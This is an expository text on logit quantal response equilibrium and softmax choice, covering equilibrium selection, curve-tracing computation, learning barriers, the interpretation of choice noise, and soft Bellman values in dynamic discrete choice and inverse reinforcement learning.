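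McKelvey and Palfrey proposed the end of the principal branch as a way to choose among Nash equilibria. The branch leads to stag when a = 1. It leads to hare when a = 3, because stag is worth only 2 against an opponent who chooses at random, even though both hunters would earn more if they both chose stag. The early, noisy part of the path therefore determines which equilibrium is selected. Friedman and Mauersberger derive conditions on the payoffs of two-player, two-action coordination games under which they can identify the selected equilibrium, and they show that many other kinds of noise would select the same one. The qualification "almost all" excludes coincidences such as a = 2, where stag and hare are equally good against a random opponent. Uniform play is then an equilibrium at every λ, and at λ = 1 a second curve crosses it, with one arm leading to stag and the other to hare. Any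 change in a, however small, removes this crossing.

If a sequence of logit equilibria converges as λ goes to infinity, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose action a's expected payoff against the limiting strategies is lower than action b's by d > 0. Far enough along the sequence, the difference is at least d/2, so the ratio of a's probability to b's is at most exp(−λd/2), which goes to zero. In the limit, players therefore use only best responses.

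Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But A is better whenever the other player has any chance of choosing A, and in a logit equilibrium noise ensures that there is always such a chance. Both players therefore choose A at least half the time at every λ, so logit equilibria cannot converge to the equilibrium in which both choose B.

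A refinement is a rule that discards implausible Nash equilibria and keeps the rest. Selten and Harsanyi obtain refinements by letting trembles and payoff disturbances, respectively, shrink to zero, but logit QRE keeps the noise. At λ = 1, the prediction for the worked game is 0.722 and 0.391, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Only the limit of the principal branch as λ goes to infinity refines Nash equilibrium, and most applications use a finite λ.

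Even a small amount of noise can move play far from any Nash equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each claim an amount of money within a fixed range. Both receive the lower of the two claims, plus a bonus for the person who made it and minus a penalty for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Goeree and colleagues report that for some bonuses the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the high end of the range. When the bonus is small, claiming slightly too much costs a player little, and it costs even less when the other player is also likely to claim a high amount.

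### Following the branch by computer

Repeatedly taking logit responses, as in the example at λ = 1, does not always lead to an equilibrium. A more reliable method traces the smooth curves on which the equilibria lie. Theodore Turocy developed it in 2005 from standard curve-tracing techniques, and the free game theory software Gambit includes it.

For the worked game, the equilibrium conditions can be written as

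log(p/(1 − p)) − λ(5q − 1) = 0 and log(q/(1 − q)) − λ(1 − 2p) = 0.

The starting point, λ = 0 with p = q = 0.5, satisfies both equations. Differentiating them there shows that p initially rises by 0.375 per unit of λ, while q initially does not change. The predictor step follows this direction in a straight line, so a step to λ = 0.1 reaches p = 0.5375 and q = 0.5. This point is slightly off the curve, so a corrector step holds λ at 0.1 and applies Newton's method to the two equations, giving p = 0.5372 and q = 0.4981. The program then calculates a new direction and repeats. It shortens the next step if the corrector needs many rounds and lengthens it if the corrector needs few. Bland's implementation uses the logarithms of the probabilities because a step in the probabilities can land below zero or above one.

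A program that only raised λ in small steps would fail wherever the curve turns back. Gambit therefore measures its steps along the curve and treats λ as another unknown that can rise or fall. It stops when no player could gain more than a hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range by changing strategy. The Gambit tutorial *Quantal response equilibria* traces the curve for Ochs's game from uniform play to the Nash equilibrium in 193 points.

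The tutorial uses McKelvey and Palfrey's rescaled payoffs, which make Column's stakes, relative to Row's, four times as large as in the table above. The Nash equilibrium is the same, but the probability of Up now peaks at about 0.62 along the path instead of 0.73, because Column responds to Row's preference for Up at a much lower λ. With a common λ, logit QRE, unlike Nash equilibrium, therefore depends on the relative size of the players' payoffs.

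To find the direction of the curve, the program has to compute how each action's payoff changes with the probability of every other action. Every action has a positive probability, so the program can't skip any combination of actions. With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 combinations. Bland and Turocy report that computing these payoffs takes most of the running time. Converting a game tree to normal form makes this worse, because the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. Hou (2026) proposes a more compact formulation that avoids the conversion.

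### Letting learning determine λ

Nothing so far determines λ. Researchers usually choose the value that best fits the data, often the same one for a whole set of games. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) instead derives λ from the game. He starts from a suggestion by McKelvey and Palfrey that players estimate payoffs more precisely as they gain experience, which would make λ rise over time. But experience helps only if other players' behaviour stays steady enough to learn about. In some games, greater precision itself makes behaviour unsteady, which limits how precise players can become.

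In Compte's model, all players switch each round to the logit response to the previous round's strategies. An equilibrium is locally stable if play that starts close to it converges to it. His procedure starts at λ = 0, where play is uniform. It repeatedly raises λ by a small amount and lets the players settle at the new equilibrium, for as long as that equilibrium is stable. The last λ at which the equilibrium is stable is the game's barrier to learning, and the equilibrium there is the prediction. If the equilibrium stays stable throughout, λ grows without limit and the players learn a Nash equilibrium.

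In the worked game, a small change in q alters Row's response by 5λp(1 − p) times as much, and a small change in p alters Column's by −2λq(1 − q) times as much. Over two rounds, any small deviation from equilibrium is therefore multiplied by

−10λ²p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

The deviation dies out if this number is between −1 and 1. At λ = 1 it is −0.48, which is why the earlier calculation converged. It reaches −1 at λ ≈ 1.51, so Compte's rule predicts that Row chooses Up with probability 0.73 and Column chooses Left with probability 0.33. At λ = 2, repeated logit responses starting from uniform play end in a cycle in which the probability of Up alternates between about 0.99 and 0.32. In larger games, the equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the matrix of all such response slopes has an absolute value below 1.

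Compte shows that, apart from exceptional cases, λ is bounded whenever a game has only mixed Nash equilibria. Players of such games never learn to play the Nash equilibrium unless it is uniform. λ can be bounded even when a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody randomises. In one of his examples, two players choose among four actions. The first three work like rock-paper-scissors: action 1 beats 3, 2 beats 1, and 3 beats 2, with a win worth 2. Action 4 also earns 2 against action 3, and earns 1 against itself. Action 1 earns θ < 1 against action 4, and all other combinations give 0. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both players to choose action 4.

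| θ | Barrier (λ) | Stable again above | Probability of action 4 at the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | none | – | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 3.24 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 2.62 | 7.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 29 | 0.30 |

Action 1 is never better than action 4, but when θ is high it is almost as good, so noisy players choose it often. That makes action 2 attractive, which makes action 3 attractive, which leads back to action 4. Very precise players would avoid action 1 and the cycle would stop, but if precision improves gradually, players have to pass through the unstable range first. Under this assumption, the predicted probability of action 4 drops from 1 at θ = 0.49 to 0.43 at θ = 0.5, even though the unstable range at θ = 0.5 is so narrow that a modest jump in precision would take players past it.

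Compte finds a much wider range of instability in a one-shot version of the centipede game. Each player picks a date from 1 to 100 at which to take. The pot grows by 1 with each date, and whoever picked the earlier date gets 70 per cent of it. The barrier is at λ = 0.3, where the most common choice is date 42. At λ = 10, the best date to pick falls step by step from 60 to 3 as the players undercut each other, then jumps back to 60 once the pot is so small that a player loses almost nothing by waiting. The cycling stops only from about λ = 30, with play near the earliest dates.

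Because the barrier comes from the game's own payoffs, multiplying all of them by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, whereas with a fixed λ the same change would make play more precise. Compte's method removes the free parameter, but its prediction depends on an assumption about how quickly players adjust. He acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would make play more stable and bring it closer to Nash equilibrium. In the worked game, if both players move only halfway to their logit response in each round, the barrier rises from 1.51 to about 2.7, and the predicted probability of Left falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

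## What the noise stands for: private tastes, mistakes or a cost of precision

The equations for logit equilibrium do not depend on where the noise comes from. Goeree and colleagues mention bounded rationality and, as the more common view in economics, influences on payoffs that the analyst can't observe. They analyse play the same way in both cases. Alternatively, there may be no shocks, and players may randomise because precise choice is costly. In a one-shot game, private tastes, mistakes and costly precision can all produce the same softmax and therefore the same equilibrium, but they do not leave the players equally well off.

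### Private tastes

In Harsanyi's games of 1973, the shocks are real payoffs. Each player knows their own shocks but only the distribution of everyone else's. Take the earlier game with unequal prizes at λ = 1, where Column chooses Left with probability 0.391 and Up is worth 0.955 more to Row than Down. Row chooses Up unless Row's private taste for Down exceeds the taste for Up by more than 0.955. With Gumbel tastes, Row therefore chooses Up with probability 0.722. Right is worth 0.444 more to Column than Left, so Column chooses Left only when Column's private taste for Left exceeds the taste for Right by more than 0.444. Neither player randomises or makes a mistake, and the logit equilibrium is an exact equilibrium of a game with private information.

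Harsanyi wanted to explain why anyone would play a mixed equilibrium. Even tiny private taste shocks almost always give a player a strict preference, and the resulting frequencies come close to the mixed equilibrium. Logit equilibrium at a finite λ requires much larger taste shocks. At λ = 1 in the example, each shock has a standard deviation of 1.28, more than the prize of 1 that Row gets for a match on Down.

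Tastes of that size are believable for commuters, who may have many reasons to prefer the bus on a particular morning. They are harder to believe in a laboratory, where the actions are often just labels and the experimenter pays for the outcome. Subjects may well be generous or spiteful, but those feelings concern outcomes, so their effect on the value of an action depends on what the other player does and is not an independent shock to each action. The tastes would also have to be new in every round, since a lasting taste for Up would make the same person keep choosing Up.

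### Mistakes

Suppose instead that the player misjudges each payoff by a Gumbel error and takes the action that looks best. The same calculation gives the same choice probabilities, but the player receives only the true payoff. In the earlier example with payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0, on average the player expects 1.680 but gets 0.660, because they tend to choose an action whose payoff they have overestimated.

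Even a player who has learned to expect this disappointment can do best by choosing the action with the highest estimate, if the errors are equally large for every action. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), describe a model by Weibull, Mattsson and Voorneveld in which the player receives a signal of each payoff with independent Gumbel noise, can make the signals more precise at a cost, and does best to follow the highest one.

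In that model, higher payoffs can leave the player worse off, because they can make the best action harder to recognise. This also happens with a fixed τ. If two actions are worth 5 and 0 and τ = 1, the player averages 4.97. If the worse action improves to 1, the player chooses it more often and averages 4.93. In general, a small improvement to an action lowers the average payoff whenever that action is worth less than the average by more than τ. This cannot happen with private tastes, since the log-sum-exp rises whenever any payoff does.

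Kirman, Laisney and Pezanis-Christou (2018), in *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test*, question payoff noise in a game where players either enter a market or stay out for a fixed payment. Players seem to have nothing to misjudge about a sure payment. With two actions, however, only the difference between the errors affects choices, so the whole error can lie in the estimate of what entry is worth, provided that this error follows a logistic distribution. A more general problem, for both tastes and mistakes, is that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for the Gumbel distribution, according to Matějka and McKay.

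Players may also judge correctly and then slip in carrying out the choice. Such slips have no obvious connection with payoffs. The errors in McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 model did not depend on payoffs, but the softmax makes a slip rarer the more it lowers the player's payoff. That would make sense if players took more care when more was at stake, but then care must take effort, or they would always be as careful as possible. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, subtract the effort of avoiding mistakes from the payoff in the player's objective.

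### Paying for precision

Let the player choose the probabilities p(a) directly, so as to maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) − τ Σ p(a) log p(a).

The first sum is the mean payoff. The second, with its minus sign but without τ, is the entropy of the choice. Entropy is zero when the player is certain to take one action and largest, at log n, when all n actions are equally likely. This problem has no shocks. The player gives up some payoff because a more random choice is easier to carry out.

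The probabilities must add up to one. At the best choice, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative of the objective with respect to p(a) must be the same number c for every action:

u(a) − τ log p(a) − τ = c.

This is the usual condition for a maximum under a constraint, with c as the Lagrange multiplier. Solving for p(a) gives exp(u(a)/τ) multiplied by a factor that is the same for all actions. Since the probabilities add up to one, that factor is 1/W, where W is again the sum of exp(u(b)/τ) over all actions b. The result is the softmax, and it is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave. The player gives every action a positive probability, since the derivative grows without limit as p(a) approaches zero.

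For the value of the optimum, take logarithms of the softmax. This gives

u(a) − τ log p(a) = τ log W

for every action. The objective is the average of the left-hand side, weighted by the probabilities, so its maximum is τ log W, the log-sum-exp. In the three-action example, always taking the best action is worth 1, choosing uniformly is worth 0.5 + log 3 = 1.599, and the softmax is worth 1.680.

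This cost oddly makes the decision worth more than its best payoff, because the objective treats certainty as the starting point and adds a bonus for randomness. If precision takes effort and random choice takes none, the cost should be τ log n minus τ times the entropy, which is zero for a uniform choice and τ log n for a certain one. The constant τ log n does not affect which probabilities are best, but it lowers the value of the decision to τ log(W/n). In the example, the softmax now has a cost of 0.078, and the decision is worth 0.660 − 0.078 = 0.582. Mattsson and Weibull point out that their approach, unlike random utility, adjusts the player's utility for the number of alternatives.

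For Kirman and colleagues, the entropy term represents exploration, in which players sometimes try the other option to stay informed about market conditions. Exploration has a real benefit only if there is a later round in which to use the information, and the entropy bonus does not shrink as the player learns. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) links an entropy cost of reducing mistakes to a neural model in which the brain's representation of value is random. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) adds the entropy term, together with aversion to risk, so that small errors in estimated payoffs do not cause learning programs to jump from one equilibrium to another. This use does not depend on whether real decision-makers find precision costly.

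### Turning shocks into costs

The match between Gumbel shocks and entropy is one case of a general result. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved that almost any distribution of additive shocks produces the same behaviour as some cost function on choice probabilities. The shocks may be correlated and differ between actions, but they must be independent of the payoffs and have a joint density that is positive everywhere. The choice probabilities must also vary smoothly with the payoffs.

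Let M(u) be the expected largest total when the payoffs are u. Like the log-sum-exp, which is the Gumbel case, M is convex and its slope with respect to u(a) is p(a). Now define the cost of a set of probabilities as

V(p) = max over u of [Σ p(a)u(a) − M(u)].

This operation is called a Legendre transform, and for a convex function like M, applying it twice returns the original function. Therefore

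M(u) = max over p of [Σ p(a)u(a) − V(p)],

and the probabilities that achieve this maximum are the choice probabilities of the model with shocks.

For centred Gumbel shocks, the bonus −V(p) is τ times the entropy. For two actions with normal shocks, it is s times the height of the standard normal curve at z, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the shocks and z is the point with probability p below it. If the first action is better by x, the best choice is z = x/s, which is the probit rule. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) explains that in every such case the bonus is the average shock on the action the player ends up choosing. The bonus is enjoyment of private tastes in one model and a saving on precision in the other, but the total is the same.

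Not every cost of precision can be translated back into private tastes. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that with four or more actions, no distribution of shocks reproduces the behaviour of a player whose cost is −Σ log p(a). Some choice rules fit neither interpretation. Suppose each action has a weight that depends only on its own payoff, and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total weight. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the softmax is the only rule of this kind that comes from additive shocks or from a cost on the choice probabilities, so the power rule for positive payoffs comes from neither.

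### Paying for information

The entropy cost so far has been an assumption about effort. Matějka and McKay derive it from a model of rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims developed for economics. The player does not know the payoffs but has prior beliefs about them and can investigate before choosing. They may ask any questions they like, at a cost of τ times the expected reduction in the entropy of their beliefs. This is roughly a charge per yes-or-no question. It is wasteful to learn two different things that lead to the same action, so the player needs at most one signal per action. The problem then reduces to choosing the probability of each action in each state of the world. The solution is

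p(a) = p₀(a) exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ p₀(b) exp(u(b)/τ),

where u(a) is the true payoff and p₀(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, averaged over all the states the player thought possible. These averages form a default distribution, which the player's investigation then adjusts. They depend on the prior and on τ, and the player in effect chooses them too. If the prior treats all actions alike, the default is uniform and the formula is the ordinary softmax.

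When the prior favours some actions, rational inattention and ordinary logit can give very different choice probabilities. Suppose a train is always worth 0.5, a bus is worth 1 on fast days and 0 on slow days, and τ = 0.5. An ordinary logit commuter takes the bus with probability 0.731 on fast days and 0.269 on slow days, however common fast days are. The table shows the choices of a rationally inattentive commuter.

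| Share of fast days | Default probability of bus | Bus on fast days | Bus on slow days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.4 | 0.284 | 0.518 | 0.127 |
| 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.164 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When fast days are rare enough, the commuter stops checking and always takes the train. If the last row gains a third option that pays 2 on slow days and loses 2 on fast ones, it becomes worth finding out which kind of day it is. A commuter who knows that the bus is fast then has reason to take it, and the probability of taking the bus on fast days jumps from 0 to 0.99. With additive shocks, a new option can never make an old one more likely, so rational inattention is not always equivalent to a model of private tastes. Rational inattention also avoids the problem of the red and blue buses, because a commuter who knows in advance that the colours are equivalent treats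 the two buses as one option.

For a fixed default, the odds between two actions still do not depend on the payoff of a third. Fosgerau and colleagues object that if an apple becomes less attractive, people should switch mostly to a mango and less to cheesecake. They replace the entropy with a more general measure and show that, with payoffs adjusted for the default, rational inattention can reproduce any model with additive shocks, including nested logit.

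These ideas are also hard to apply to logit equilibrium. Players in equilibrium already know the payoff table and one another's probabilities, so it is unclear what they would investigate. Perhaps they still have to work out which action is best. Even then, the result is logit equilibrium only if the default is uniform, and a player who has met the same game many times has little reason to start from a uniform default.

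### What the decision is worth

Tastes, mistakes and costs all give the same softmax probabilities, so observing one decision many times cannot show which of them produced the choices. The value of the decision differs between the three. The table gives this value for τ = 1, first with two actions worth 1 and 0.5 and then with a third action worth 0 added.

| Source of the softmax | Two actions | Three actions |
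|---|---|---|
| Private tastes | 1.474 | 1.680 |
| Entropy as a bonus | 1.474 | 1.680 |
| Mistakes | 0.811 | 0.660 |
| Precision as a cost, uniform choice free | 0.781 | 0.582 |

The player chooses the third action with probability 0.186 in all four cases, but even the direction of the change differs. A player with private tastes can benefit from the third action, since they will sometimes like it best. A player who makes mistakes will sometimes choose it in error, and a player with a cost of precision has to spend effort avoiding it.

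Distinguishing between the explanations requires other evidence, such as behaviour after the environment changes. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) shows that ordinary logit can fit the choices of a rationally inattentive player but gives wrong predictions for new conditions, because the default changes too. In the bus example with 40 per cent fast days, the default looks like a fixed dislike of the bus worth 0.46. If fast days fall to 30 per cent, an analyst who kept that figure would still predict a probability of 0.518 for the bus on fast days, but the true probability is 0.164. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2024) models effort and noise explicitly so that estimates of preferences do not absorb them.

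Choices between sets of actions would be more direct evidence. Before learning their tastes, a player with private tastes would give up as much as 0.206 in payoff to have the third action available. A player who knew they made mistakes would give up as much as 0.151 to have it removed. In a game with several moves, players make such choices whenever an early move determines which actions they will have later.

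## Three ways to value a later noisy decision

A player who chooses between later sets of actions has to put a value on decisions that have not happened yet, even when there are no opponents. For a single player who moves between states, the action value from Markov games becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

where r is the payoff now, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The player applies a softmax at temperature τ to these action values. There are three main candidates for V, the value of a state:

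- Policy-based value: V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where π is the softmax of the same Q.
- Optimal value: V(s) = max Q(s, a), the value of the best action in s.
- Soft value: V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), the log-sum-exp.

The player chooses noisily now in all three cases. With policy-based values, the player expects to be just as noisy later. With optimal values, the player expects to make no mistakes later, although they will. With soft values, the player expects later noise and counts a benefit from it, either favourable shocks or an entropy bonus.

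### How far apart the values can be

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, defines the optimal value of a state as the highest expected discounted payoff that any policy can achieve from there. The policy-based value is the expected discounted payoff of the player's own policy, so it can't exceed the optimal value.

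Optimal values, in turn, never exceed soft values. The sum inside the log-sum-exp includes a term for the best action, so the log-sum-exp is at least as large as the maximum. If we start with V equal to zero in every state and apply the optimal and soft equations repeatedly, the soft values are at least as large as the optimal ones after each round, because higher next-state values cannot lower Q. Both calculations converge, so the order also holds in the limit.

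The gap between soft and optimal values has a simple bound. If no state has more than |A| actions, the sum has at most |A| terms, none larger than the term for the best action. The log-sum-exp therefore exceeds the maximum by at most τ log|A|. Each round of the calculation adds at most this amount to the gap and multiplies the gap from later steps by γ. The total is at most

τ log|A| · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

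The gap reaches the bound if every state has |A| equally good actions. With two actions per state, τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft value is then 69.3 higher than the optimal value, even if every payoff is zero.

With two actions, the average payoff under a softmax is at most 0.278τ below the better action's payoff. By a similar argument, policy-based values are then at most 0.278τ/(1 − γ) below optimal ones.

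### A sure payoff or a menu

Suppose a player with λ = 1 and no discounting chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a menu, which is a later choice between payoffs of 1 and 0. At the menu, the player takes the 1 with probability 0.731, whichever valuation they used in the first choice. The policy-based value of the menu is therefore 0.731, its optimal value is 1, and its soft value is log(e + 1) = 1.313. Applying the softmax to the sure payoff and each of these values in turn gives the following probabilities. The last column shows the player's average payoff, excluding the shocks.

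| Valuation | Value of the menu | Probability of choosing the menu | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | 0.731 | 0.433 | 0.884 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.500 | 0.866 |
| Soft | 1.313 | 0.578 | 0.845 |

The menu can never yield more than the sure payoff and may yield less. A player who foresees their own mistakes therefore tends to avoid it, while one who doesn't is indifferent. The player with soft values prefers the menu and earns the least, but the lower earnings are a loss only if the noise consists of mistakes. If it consists of private tastes, the player also gains an average of 1.017 from favourable shocks over the two decisions.

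### One decision or two

With soft values, the player takes the sure 1 with probability 0.422, the 1 from the menu with probability 0.422, and the 0 with probability 0.155. A single softmax over payoffs of 1, 1 and 0 would give the same probabilities, so deciding in two steps makes no difference.

This holds in any tree without chance moves or discounting. The soft value V(s) is τ times the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, so the probability of an action that leads to s′ is

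π(a | s) = exp((r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))/τ).

To get the probability of a whole path, multiply these terms along it. The value of every state between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value at the end is zero, which leaves

p(path) = exp((total payoff − V(start))/τ).

The probability of a path is therefore proportional to exp(total payoff/τ), no matter how many decisions it contains.

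The cancellation fails with policy-based values. The average payoff at a decision is lower than the log-sum-exp by τ times the entropy H of the choice, so every decision after the first multiplies the weight of the paths through it by exp(−H). In the example, H is 0.582 and the factor is 0.559, so the three paths have weights of 2.718, 1.519 and 0.559 instead of 2.718, 2.718 and 1. Optimal values also reduce the weight of paths with extra decisions, but the factor is the probability of the best action at the later decision, here 0.731.

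The difference matters to researchers who infer drivers' preferences from their routes. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two share a first stretch of road and divide later. With policy-based or optimal values, the driver takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With soft values, the driver takes each route a third of the time. Rawat and Rust call the first pattern a bias towards paths with fewer branches, and attribute it to an early method of inverse reinforcement learning that applied the softmax to optimal values. Ziebart (2008) avoided this bias in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by defining one probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions.

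Giving whole paths equal probabilities is not always sensible, though. Suppose the two routes that divide late differ only in which lane the driver uses for the last hundred metres. With soft values, two thirds of drivers still choose the road that leads to these two routes. As in the red bus and blue bus problem, near copies distort a choice, but here they appear after it. Policy-based values avoid this distortion because a second copy of an action does not change the average payoff.

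### Staying or leaving

If a decision tree has no loops, the player can calculate policy-based values backwards from the end, and there is only one solution. If the same state can recur, there may be several solutions.

Suppose staying has a payoff of 0.2 and returns the player to the same choice, while leaving has a payoff of 0 and ends the process. Let γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, and let x be the action value of staying, so x = 0.2 + 0.99V. Since leaving is worth 0, the policy-based value V is the probability of staying times x, which gives V = x/(1 + exp(−x)). Three policies satisfy both equations.

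| Probability of staying | Value of the state | Average number of stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.630 | 0.334 | 1.7 |
| 0.934 | 2.47 | 14 |
| 0.999999998 | 20.0 | 485 million |

Each policy is self-consistent. A player who expects to leave soon sees little value in staying and so does leave soon, while a player who expects to stay almost forever values staying at 20 and so almost never leaves by mistake. Both players have the same payoffs and precision, and both have correct beliefs about their own behaviour.

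If the player keeps recalculating V from the previous estimate, any starting value below 2.47 leads to 0.334 and any higher one leads to 20. The middle solution, 2.47, is therefore unstable. With a time limit, V is zero after the last round. Working backwards from there leads to the lowest solution and a staying probability of 0.63 in the early rounds, even if the limit is a million rounds away.

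The soft value equation V = log(1 + exp(0.2 + 0.99V)) has only one solution, just above 20, where the player almost never leaves. The optimal value is also unique and equals 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20.

To see why soft values are always unique, consider one round of the calculation as an operator T that turns one set of action values into the next:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/τ).

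This is the soft Bellman operator. If two sets of action values differ by at most Δ everywhere, each exponential from one set is at most exp(Δ/τ) times its counterpart from the other, and so is each sum. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ then shows that the two soft values of any state differ by at most Δ. When we apply T, the payoff r cancels from the difference, averaging over next states cannot increase it, and multiplying by γ scales it down, so the new action values differ by at most γΔ.

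An operator is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. As with logit responses at low λ, this rules out a second solution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof and adds that the calculation converges from any starting point, and that the error after k rounds is at most γ^k times the initial error. The same reasoning applies to optimal values, since raising every action value by at most Δ can't raise their maximum by more than Δ.

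It does not apply to the softmax average. If two actions are worth 2 and 0, their softmax average is 1.762. If the better action's value rises to 3, the average rises by 1.096 to 2.858, while the log-sum-exp rises by only 0.922. The average rises by more than 1 because the better action is worth more and the player also chooses it more often. Discounting offsets this amplification if γ is small enough. With one action fixed at 0, as in the example of staying or leaving, the average never rises by more than about 1.1 times the improvement, so there is only one solution whenever γ is below 0.909.

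In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believed was the first example of a decision problem in which the softmax average has two solutions. They ran a standard learning program on it that updates its estimates from the actions it actually takes. The estimates never settled, because random fluctuations kept moving them between the two solutions. Such problems seem uncommon. Of 200 random problems they tested, three had more than one solution, and in eight the calculation had not finished after 1,000 rounds.

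Policy-based values can have multiple solutions and still be valid. *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the self-consistent policies are exactly the points at which policy gradient with an entropy bonus, a common learning method, can come to rest. But payoffs and precision may not be enough to predict behaviour, because the prediction can also depend on how the player expects to act.

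Asadi and Littman's remedy is to replace the average with

τ log((1/n) Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)),

where n is the number of actions. This is the soft value minus τ log n, and it gives a contraction for the same reason. They then adjust the softmax temperature separately in each state until the player's average payoff equals this value. For the menu of 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.620 at λ = 1, and a softmax has that average at λ = 0.49. The solution is now unique, but the player no longer has the same precision everywhere.

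### Where the soft Bellman equation comes from

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended McFadden's random utility model to decisions that affect the future. He studied how Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. The state is the distance a bus has run on its current engine. Running costs rise with this distance, while replacing the engine has a large immediate cost and resets the distance to zero.

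A policy that is exactly optimal for these costs would treat all buses in the same state alike, unless there was a tie. Real decisions don't follow such a clear rule. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also saw a shock ε(a) to the payoff of each action, which the data do not record. For Zurcher the full state is s together with the shocks, and its value is

V(s, ε) = max [r(s, a) + ε(a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

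where the maximum is over actions and V(s′) is the average of V(s′, ε′) over the next period's shocks ε′. Zurcher can use this average because each period brings new shocks, which do not depend on earlier shocks or actions once the state is known.

Apart from ε(a), the expression in brackets is Q(s, a). V(s, ε) is therefore the largest of several totals Q(s, a) + ε(a). If the shocks are centred Gumbel shocks with scale τ, the average of the largest total is the log-sum-exp. Averaging both sides gives the soft Bellman equation,

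V(s) = τ log Σ exp([r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/τ).

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Choice probabilities are the softmax of Q, as in a one-shot decision. To estimate the costs, Rust's method solves the equation for many candidate costs and keeps those that make the recorded decisions most likely. The contraction property guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution for each candidate.

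The entropy route starts from a player with no shocks who chooses a policy to maximise the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) + τH(π(· | s)),

where H(π(· | s)) is the entropy of the choice in state s. Once the future has a value, each state poses the one-shot entropy problem with Q in place of u. Its solution is the softmax and its optimum is the log-sum-exp, which gives the same equation for V. Since the equation has only one solution, the Gumbel and entropy players have the same action values and the same policy. Kang concludes that no record of states and actions could tell them apart.

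For both players, Rawat and Rust also split the soft value into the discounted sum of expected payoffs r and the discounted sum of expected shocks to the actions that the player will choose. In each state, the expected shock to the chosen action equals the entropy bonus, as in a one-shot choice.

Rawat and Rust find the shock interpretation easier to defend, because it is unclear why a person should care about the entropy of a policy. Matějka and McKay's cost of information would be a reason, but their model covers a single decision. Rawat and Rust point out that when a player gathers information over many decisions, the player's beliefs also change, so the state would have to include them.

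We can infer little about payoffs from choices in either version. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that any policy that gives every action positive probability is the soft optimum for payoffs of log π(a | s) at τ = 1. With these payoffs, every state has a soft value of zero because the probabilities add up to one. A player who plans far ahead can therefore have the same choice probabilities as one who has different payoffs and nothing to gain or lose from the future.

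### When the two models agree

The weight on entropy has to equal the scale of the shocks. *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, a page in econirl's software documentation, explains that researchers usually set both to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit for payoffs.

The shocks also have to be centred. A common mean μ doesn't affect a one-shot choice, but over time it adds μ to the player's expected payoff at every later decision. Kang shows that this doesn't affect choices in a problem that never ends, because every action leads to the same number of later decisions. All action values rise by γμ/(1 − γ), so their differences stay the same.

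The mean of the shocks matters when some actions lead to more decisions than others. In the menu example, suppose the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with m = 0 and τ = 1, so that their mean is 0.577. The menu is then worth 1.313 + 0.577 = 1.890, while the sure payoff is still worth 1 because no decision follows it. The probability of choosing the menu rises from 0.578 to 0.709, although the payoffs and the spread of the shocks are the same. Centring the shocks also ensures that a forced move, where the player has only one action, has no effect on values. With a positive mean, each forced move would make a path more valuable.

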